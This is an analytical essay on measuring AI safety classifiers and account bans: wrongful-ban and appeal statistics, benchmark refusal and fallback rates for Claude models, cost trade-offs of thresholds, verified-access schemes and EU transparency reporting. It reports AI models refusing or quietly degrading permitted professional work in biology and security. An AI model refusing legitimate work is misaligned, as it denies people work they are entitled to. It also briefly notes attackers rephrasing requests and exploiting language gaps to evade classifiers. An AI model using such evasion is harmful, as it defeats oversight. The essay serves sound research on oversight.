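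The same month, Anthropic banned Peter Steinberger, the founder of the AI agent platform OpenClaw, over "suspicious signals" and reinstated him within hours. Anthropic gave no official reason, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. Steinberger guessed that he had triggered the ban while trying to get a Claude feature to work with OpenClaw. He and Molina complained to a large audience, so the speed of these reversals may not be typical.

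Less prominent users describe a slower and less successful process. IT之家 mentions a developer who lost a paid account on 3 October 2026. Anthropic rejected the appeal with a general reference to its Usage Policy, then answered a further appeal by saying its decision was final. The article calculates from Anthropic's figures that 10.5% of appeals succeed. We would expect a low success rate if Anthropic had rightly banned most of the people who appealed, so the figure doesn't prove the article's claim that appealing is nearly useless.

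Later that month, users complained that Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which adds that Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. Anthropic's help page lists creating an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, but doesn't mention citizenship. If the subscriber opened the account in New Zealand and broke no other rule, the ban looks wrongful, but no one can check this without knowing the reason for the ban.

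Anthropic doesn't explain on its appeals page why it withholds such details. An obvious reason would be that people who misuse Claude could learn from a precise explanation what to hide next time. This is a good argument for keeping detection signals secret, but a weaker one for not naming the broken rule. Telling someone that a ban concerns their location reveals much less than telling them that their computer's time zone led to it.

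The lack of explanation probably also reduces the number of reversals, which makes the bans look more accurate than they are. A user who doesn't know the accusation can't send the evidence that would disprove it, so reviewers are likely to uphold more wrongful bans. Users also can't judge their chances as easily, so some with a good case may not appeal.

### Re-reviewing a random sample of bans

Anthropic could measure wrongful bans much better by having experts judge a sample that includes uncontested cases, as Studdert and Mello did with malpractice claims. It would pick 1,000 bans at random, remove any record of the decision or of an appeal, and mix them with accounts it had investigated but not banned, so that reviewers couldn't assume every account had broken the rules. Two reviewers would judge each account separately, and a third would settle disagreements.

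If they found 20 wrongful bans, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. That would mean between 140,000 and 350,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. Under favourable assumptions, the appeal figures give a far wider range, from 42,000 to 1.2 million.

If reviewers wrongly cleared 1% of the banned users who had broken the rules, they would report a wrongful-ban rate of about 3% when the true rate was 2%. Anthropic could estimate this error by including some accounts whose history it knew for certain. For regional bans, the stored conversations may not show where the user lives, so reviewers would sometimes have to ask for proof. Anthropic would also need to set the sample aside as the bans happen, because banned users can delete their accounts.

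The same reviewers could test the explanations for the 2026 jump. Anthropic would give them 500 appeals from late 2025 and 500 from early 2026, shuffled and without dates or outcomes. If Anthropic's own reviewers had only become more generous, these reviewers should find about the same share of wrongful bans in both groups. If they found many more in the 2026 group, Anthropic could look up what had triggered those bans. If a single detection rule had triggered most of them, that would point to a faulty batch, while many different rules would suggest that enforcement had become less accurate overall.

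## What do wrongful blocks cost legitimate users?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic published that figure on launch day, so it must come from testing or early access, not public use. It also averages over people who use Claude for very different things. Suppose biologists and security professionals account for 30 of every 1,000 sessions, and the safeguards switch 27 of those to a weaker model, along with 13 of the other 970. The average is 4%, but the specialists are switched in 90% of their sessions, compared with 1.3% for everyone else.

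A low average rate can hide a much higher rate for the users affected, as another of Fable's launch safeguards shows. It covered work on building advanced AI models, and it quietly weakened Fable's answers instead of switching to another model. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their traffic. If they each sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%, still a hundred times the overall rate.

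### Refusals on benchmarks

Independent testers found rates much higher than 5% in some subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran its usual tests on Fable with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI, which does similar work, reports in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that it also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable refused so often, especially on biology and cybersecurity. The table combines Artificial Analysis's results with others reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

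| Test | Content | Tasks refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Office and other professional work | 2% |
| Intelligence Index | A mix of ten tests | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | | Nearly 100% |

None of these rates describes user traffic. The 8% depends on how many science questions Artificial Analysis chose to include, and most people rarely ask Claude exam questions. Benchmarks are more useful for comparing subjects. If everyday questions about biology and cybersecurity were blocked as often as Vals AI's, they must have come up in fewer than 5% of sessions, or Anthropic's average would have been higher.

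How much a refusal affects a legitimate user depends on whether another model answers instead. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. The difference comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus got right, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the test. A developer without a fallback would have received no answer to those questions. Yet the same change in scoring lowered Fable's overall result on the Vals Index by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

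The August 2026 update to the biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but it seems to have done little for professionals. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Fable 5.1 10,552 times on its own benchmarks in September. On one test of drug-development tasks, the model answered only 7 of 100. It refused every long task in the collection. Some refusals concerned pathogens, where the danger is easy to see, but Fable also refused to interpret how human genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug. It never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as zebrafish.

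Some of these refusals are correct under Anthropic's rules, since Anthropic said in August that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional drug development. LatchBio's rates also depend on the software that connected the model to its tools. On one test, Fable refused 49.3% of the time with one program and 16.8% with another, so biologists can't reliably estimate how often their own work will be interrupted, even from a benchmark in their subject.

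### Measuring the cost in real use

Complaints are the easiest evidence to find. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude refused and suggested applying for verified access. The account shows that a seemingly ordinary question could trigger a block, but not how often this happened. People with an audience are more likely to complain in public, and nobody could complain about Fable's hidden downgrades until someone noticed them in a 319-page safety document.

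A company can also examine what users do after a block. Many will rephrase the question, which takes time and may cost money, since The Decoder reports that rerouted requests still count towards the bill. But attackers rephrase too, so a count of retries includes both legitimate users, such as biologists, and people testing the classifier. Abandoned sessions are also ambiguous, because someone who leaves after being rerouted to a weaker model may have given up or may have received a good answer.

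Some users leave altogether. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. But customers also switch because of price or quality, and a routing company benefits when they use several models. Anthropic could check whether use falls more sharply among people it recently blocked, but those people also do different work from everyone else.

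Some people apply for verified access because the blocks cause them enough trouble to make filling out a form worthwhile, but others simply want a more capable model. The number of applications also leaves out anyone who doesn't qualify or hasn't heard of the programme, and one application may cover a whole company.

Anthropic also expects Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from a new rule that lets people use Fable to find vulnerabilities. As with the biology update, the figure therefore doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier became, although security professionals benefit either way.

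A randomised comparison would give better evidence. Anthropic could let through a random half of the probably harmless requests in its safety margin, then compare how many people in each group retried, finished the task or came back the following week. It would need about 6,500 users in each group to detect a fall from 80% to 78% in the share who come back, which is feasible for a large company. If it didn't want to let any extra requests through, it could compare users whose requests scored just above and just below the threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with Facebook comments.

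Both designs measure the harm to legitimate users from borderline blocks only. A virologist whose questions all score far above the threshold would never be in either comparison, and no responsible company would answer a random sample of the most dangerous requests to measure the harm of refusing them.

### What the weaker model gets wrong

A fallback harms the user less than a refusal, but the answer may be worse. On average, the loss can be small. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index and Fable 5 scored 60. Biology requests on Fable now fall back to Opus 5, so a user might have lost nothing at the time of that release.

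The gap widened again with Fable 5.1, at least in science, where Anthropic measured 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for Opus 5 on a test of research tasks. An example from LatchBio shows what such a gap can mean in practice. Several programs had searched a genome for missing stretches of DNA and disagreed about how many there were. Fable counted only those that at least two programs had found, while Opus 5 accepted everything any program reported and greatly overcounted. A biologist who got Opus 5's answer might not realise it was wrong, and so would never report the fallback.

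Interruptions can also waste work. Outside the biosecurity tests, most of the refusals LatchBio recorded came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens.

When safeguards block a model, a fallback to other models can complete some of the work. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), other models had to help with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fable scored 85.02% with their help counted and 79.03% without it, so about 16 of the 23 tasks succeeded. That is a 70% success rate, compared with 86% on the tasks Fable did alone, but the tasks that trigger safeguards may simply be harder.

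Comparing the same model under two sets of safeguards avoids this problem. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can get, is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Anthropic doesn't give the share of tasks in which safeguards intervened. If it was 10%, and safeguards caused the whole gap, they turned about half of those tasks from successes into failures. For the next pair of models, on the test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points (74.6% against 75.3%). Both gaps are averages over all tasks, including the many in which no safeguard intervened.

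### Weighing false blocks against misses

A developer that knew all these costs would still have to compare them with the harm that the blocks prevent. The usual way is to add up the expected cost of both kinds of mistake:

expected cost = false blocks × cost per false block + misses × harm per miss

A hypothetical developer receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and each false block costs the user $5 in lost time. The developer can choose among three thresholds. The middle one produces the same false alarms and misses as the classifier in the running example.

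| Threshold | False blocks | Misses | Total cost if a miss does $100 of harm | If $1,000 | If $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 30 | **$4,000** | $31,000 | $3,001,000 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 10 | $6,000 | **$15,000** | $1,005,000 |
| Low | 10,000 | 2 | $50,200 | $52,000 | **$250,000** |

Each threshold is the cheapest (in bold) under a different assumption about harm. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 8 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 1,125 for each extra catch. The move is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request does at least 1,125 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one, which here means at least $5,625 per miss.

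Flag statistics don't measure the harm per miss, so a developer could know its precision and recall perfectly and still not know which threshold to choose. For biological weapons, that harm is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage. If one miss in a million leads to an attack, the harm per miss is $1 million and the low threshold is best. If one in a billion does, the harm is $1,000 and the middle threshold is best. Nobody has the data to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

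The formula should also count only the harm that the block would prevent. A miss does little additional damage if the attacker can get the same help from the fallback model or from another company. The formula also treats misses as separate events, but a universal jailbreak would produce many of them.

### Who bears the cost?

Anthropic defends wide blocking in biology by arguing that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", though it doesn't estimate the probability or the damage. It also argues that capable attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. To show how similar the two can look, it cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked only obviously dangerous requests would be easy to fool with a plausible story about a new medicine.

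Developers acknowledge that wrongful blocks hurt legitimate users. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its restrictions had created friction for good-faith security work, because a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. It says much the same about its life sciences safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called Fable's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" at launch.

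Critics object that this caution harms researchers and defenders. Goldman (2026) collected several reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that people working on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. Both were criticizing the hidden limits on AI development, which Anthropic made visible within days, with an apology. Their complaints are therefore weaker evidence about the weapons classifiers, whose fallbacks users could see from the start.

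The objection has more force in cybersecurity, because blocking a defender can cause harm. If one false block in 10,000 leaves a flaw unfixed that later costs someone $1 million, each false block costs on average $100 more than the user's lost time. The low threshold in the example above would then be worthwhile only if a miss did at least $118,000 of harm, about twenty times as much as before. Attackers may also be able to use other models. OpenAI expects many companies to offer models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's classifiers.

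The case for broad blocking seems stronger for biological weapons than for routine security work, because reducing even a small chance of catastrophe can justify interrupting a great many legitimate sessions. Blocking searches for ordinary software flaws may stop more defenders than attackers.

A developer's incentives don't fully match those of its users or the public. A false block mostly harms users, and the developer notices only if they complain or leave. Missed misuse mostly harms the public, but it can hurt the developer too. After a single reported bypass in June, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable for more than two weeks. A company that has been through this has reason to block more than its users would choose, whether or not the bypass was dangerous.

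### Verified access

Developers can reduce the cost for known professionals without raising the threshold for everyone. Anthropic was already doing this in May 2025, when it manually vetted some users and exempted them from its weapons classifiers. Its current scheme for security work is much larger. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
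|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Tests of power grids or bank transfer systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later, under an earlier version of the programme. According to the newsletter, the block was right because Claude had no way to verify who was asking. It also suggests that Anthropic may have favoured people with public work tied to an organisation, such as published research or credited discoveries of vulnerabilities.

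Anthropic's current rules for approving users leave out some legitimate ones. Individuals need a paid plan and a government identity document, and they can apply only for the lowest tier. For organisations, Anthropic considers the legal environment they work in, and it is more cautious about those whose main customers are military, intelligence or law-enforcement agencies. Most approved users have to let Anthropic retain their data, and any of them may still be blocked from doing permitted work.

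Biologists have had to wait longer. In September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in a similar programme for the life sciences, and other biology and chemistry researchers were limited to its Opus models. By November they could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI offers its special access for life scientists only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

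Verification also creates a new way to miss misuse, because an attacker who takes over an approved account faces weaker safeguards. This is presumably why Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and, at the higher tiers, background checks. The programme is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm from false blocks than it adds through missed misuse. A low flag rate among verified users can't show whether it does, because Anthropic has made the classifiers less likely to flag them.

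As professionals join the cybersecurity programme, the flag rate among the remaining users also changes. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 false flags in the running example come from security professionals, and that half of these professionals move from Fable to Mythos, taking 1% of the traffic with them. The programme doesn't cover Fable, so Fable's figures no longer include them. Fable's flags fall from 1,090 to 798 per million requests, and precision rises from 8% to 11%, even though the classifier is no more accurate and just as many people are attempting misuse.

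Professionals who remain unverified are interrupted just as often as before. They are more likely to be students, freelancers or people in countries where Anthropic is reluctant to grant access, and they probably have less influence than the large security firms that joined. Complaints may therefore fall faster than the number of wrongful blocks. On Opus and Sonnet, verified users stay in the total but trigger fewer flags, which also lowers the flag rate. To find out whether a classifier had improved, Anthropic would have to compare the two periods using only accounts that had never joined.

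## What must developers disclose, and what can outsiders check?

Anthropic voluntarily publishes its worldwide totals of bans, appeals and reversals. Anthropic (2025) described them as "a starting point" when it began periodic reporting in February 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no totals for bans or appeals, but it lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the CyberTipline for January to June 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. Outsiders can therefore roughly compare the two companies' child-safety reports, but not their bans.

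### The EU's reporting rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main law that requires statistics of this kind. It regulates services that carry or find other people's content, such as web hosts, social networks and search engines. Under Article 15, all but small firms must report every year on the content they restricted, the complaints they received and the error rates of their automated tools. Article 24 also requires figures on disputes that users took to outside bodies. Under Article 42, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down error rates by language.

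The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) prescribes a common transparency report template, which companies have had to use since 1 July 2025. They must publish each report within two months of the end of the period it covers. The first deadline fell in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

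The template separates complaints about suspended accounts from complaints about removed posts. It also has separate fields for decisions the company upheld, reversed or partly reversed, and for complaints that ended without a decision. Anthropic's worldwide figures don't include that last group, so readers can't tell how many of its 398,000 appeals were still waiting for an answer.

Companies must give the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system that removes content, and explain how they measured them. Accuracy here is the share of decisions that were right. *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* argues that accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, because a classifier that never flags anything is then almost always right. It also argues that the law should be read as requiring precision and recall.

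In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy criticises the DSA for requiring mostly counts of companies' actions and few measures of whether those actions were right. His example is Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content, which roughly doubled in late 2024. Total appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, so Meta had probably made more mistakes, but nobody outside the company could calculate how many.

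The instructions for the Commission's template explicitly require precision and recall, and a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. Davy therefore goes too far in saying that the template left the measures unchanged. But his criticism still applies to decisions made by people, because companies don't have to report how accurate their human reviewers are. If a person makes the final decision on every ban, a company can comply without revealing how often its bans are wrong. The template also has no field for the number of items scanned, so readers can't calculate a flag rate from it.

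### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Legislators designed the DSA mainly for posts, shops and search results, and it is often unclear how it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot. Anthropic's first report under the common template covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. The report's overview doesn't list these features, but web search appears to be one, since Anthropic reports having its search provider block illegal web addresses. The report excludes anything customers send through the API.

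The overview describes Anthropic's classifiers and hash matching, and the statistics are in accompanying spreadsheets. Anthropic says it filled these in only as far as practicable, because the template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Outsiders couldn't use even complete spreadsheets to check the 1.45 million bans that Anthropic reported for July to December 2025, because that total is worldwide, covers two fewer months than the spreadsheets and isn't limited to certain features.

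OpenAI has reported under the DSA for longer. In the accuracy section of its report for 2024, it said that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on "area under precision recall curve", a score that summarises precision across all levels of recall. The section gave no error rate for any system. An improvement of about 42% could be a rise from 0.20 to 0.28 or from 0.50 to 0.71, so readers can't tell whether the model is good without knowing the starting score.

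OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT and its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* also explains counting rules that could easily mislead a reader. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so the number of suspensions includes people who only received a warning. If it removes a conversation and closes the account, it counts two actions for one piece of content.

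OpenAI also calculates the median response time for a category from the medians of its subcategories, without weighting them. If it answered 1,000 notices in one subcategory within an hour each, and five notices in each of two others after 100 hours each, the published median would be 100 hours, even though it answered about 99% of the notices within an hour.

Outsiders can test some of this. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened an account in the name of a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and had two conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. They submitted 20 reports of harmful answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one got a response. Twenty reports from one account are too few to estimate a general rate, but the method is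 sound. It works like planting harmful requests to test a classifier, and it needs no help from the company.

### ChatGPT's new obligations

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now lists 185.6 million. Anthropic said its EU user numbers were far below the threshold in the six months to October 2025, so Claude has only the lighter duties.

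From January 2027, OpenAI will have to report twice a year, assess the risks its service poses to society and pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study those risks. This could give outsiders their first legal route to data on how often ChatGPT's safeguards fail.

How much the audits can check depends on what ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the European Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. By the same logic, auditors might examine only ChatGPT's search results. But OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. If it doesn't, the audits may not cover the classifiers that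 flag requests about weapons or cyberattacks.

### How reliable are the EU reports?

Social platforms have already published figures in the new format. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found problems in all of them. They also collected the platforms' own figures for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation, which appear in the first columns below.

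The last column is a consistency check that anyone can do with those three numbers. Recall and precision together determine how many mistakes a system makes for each real violation, and accuracy gives the number of mistakes per item. Dividing one by the other gives the share of violations in the data on which the platform tested its system:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

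| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
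| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

A share of 145% is impossible, so Snapchat can't have calculated all three figures from the same decisions. It may have averaged them over different systems or countries. Other platforms may have done something similar, which would make their implied shares unreliable too.

If the shares are roughly right, the recall figures aren't comparable. Facebook seems to have measured its 52% recall on something close to ordinary traffic, while nearly everything in the test data behind TikTok's 93.8% broke the rules. TikTok's data would look like this if it tested its system on posts it already suspected. The calculation would then leave out violations that nobody had noticed, and recall would look too high. Precision would look too high as well, since even flagging these posts at random would be right 96% of the time.

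YouTube could have achieved its reported accuracy of 98.9% by never removing anything. Its reported recall of 0.15% is hard to believe. YouTube said it acted against users' content on its own initiative about 30 million times. If half of those actions were automatic, that recall would imply more than 8 billion violations in six months, or about 18 for each of its monthly users in the EU. YouTube probably measured something other than what the template calls recall.

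The counts of actions have similar problems. Platforms must publish periodic reports and also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, so the totals should match. Facebook's totals differ by only 7%. But the database contains just 170,000 of the 30 million actions that YouTube reported taking against user content on its own initiative, and none of the nearly 21 million that X reported. Trujillo and colleagues gave X the lowest possible score for its database records and one of the highest for its report, and suspect that separate teams prepared the two.

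Even the reported number of users, which readers need to turn counts into rates, can be wrong. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

The common format still makes the reports more useful, because outsiders can now find such errors with software. Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* combines the reports of 30 services in a searchable dashboard. AI companies' reports could be compared in the same way, but the errors in the social platforms' figures suggest that readers should check the AI companies' figures before drawing conclusions.

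### Measuring what users see

Meta's prevalence figure and YouTube's similar violative view rate are better measures of what gets past moderation. Both companies sample from views, so a video with a million views is a million times as likely to be included as a video with one. The results show how often users saw violating material, not how much of it exists. When YouTube introduced its measure in 2021, it reported that 0.16–0.18% of views were of videos that broke any of its rules.

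At Meta's request, the accounting firm EY examined Meta's enforcement figures for the end of 2021 and concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly. The DSA has since required yearly audits of the largest platforms. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the law's most important innovations, because critics have long treated platforms' own reports as public relations. But Davy finds that the audit reports so far rarely contain the measures needed to judge whether moderation works.

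An AI developer could publish a similar figure by sampling answers instead of views, since most chatbot answers have only one reader. OpenAI did such sampling when it checked its forecasts of harassment and other violations against real conversations. This would work less well for the most dangerous misuse. Violent videos do harm by reaching many viewers, but a single answer about a pathogen could do enormous harm with only one reader.

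### Laws on frontier AI

California's and New York's laws on the most capable AI models don't require developers to publish flag rates, ban totals or the error rates of their classifiers, and neither does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Companies that sign the EU code agree to give regulators risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

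Incident reports can describe failures that statistics don't show, such as a single jailbreak that led to a real attack. But they cover only failures that the developer discovered, so a company with poor detection may have fewer incidents to report than one with good detection.

### Should developers publish more?

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If they published their detection rules, attackers could write requests that avoid them. Detailed error rates could also help attackers. Suppose a company reported a recall of 95% in English and 60% in Maltese, which is the kind of breakdown the DSA requires of the largest services. Attackers would know to try Maltese first. For spam, that risk seems acceptable, and Maltese speakers deserve to know that the system protects them less well. For biological weapons, it would be safer to publish one overall figure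 and show the breakdown only to auditors.

An overall figure for precision or recall gives attackers much less than the rules themselves would. All eight platforms in Trujillo and colleagues' study published both figures without publishing their rules. Anthropic has already revealed more about its weapons classifiers, including their design, how often they refuse real traffic and how long experts took to find a weakness, so it would be hard to argue that their precision is too dangerous to publish.

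Privacy is a stronger objection to measuring error rates than to publishing them. To estimate recall, someone has to read conversations that no classifier flagged, nearly all of which are innocent. Publishing the resulting percentage exposes nobody. Companies can reduce the intrusion by removing names and using only conversations from people who agreed to share them, as OpenAI does in its simulations, but they will then miss some misuse.

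Developers have a commercial reason to keep some denominators secret. If Anthropic announced that it had banned 2% of its accounts, anyone could divide the 11.4 million bans by 0.02 and learn that it had 570 million accounts. But developers can publish precision, recall and the share of bans that were wrongful without revealing the size of their business.

Companies may also worry that the public will misunderstand the figures. A headline that 92% of a company's flags are wrong would sound like a scandal, even if the company had deliberately accepted false alarms to catch more misuse. In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures, although Davy says the company already used both measures internally. Ambiguous cases are a reason to explain how reviewers handle them, and perhaps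 to publish a range, but they don't justify withholding the figures.

Outside auditors could resolve much of the conflict by examining the traffic in confidence and publishing only the results. They could check precision with flagged requests alone, but to check recall they would also need unflagged traffic or permission to send planted requests through the live system.
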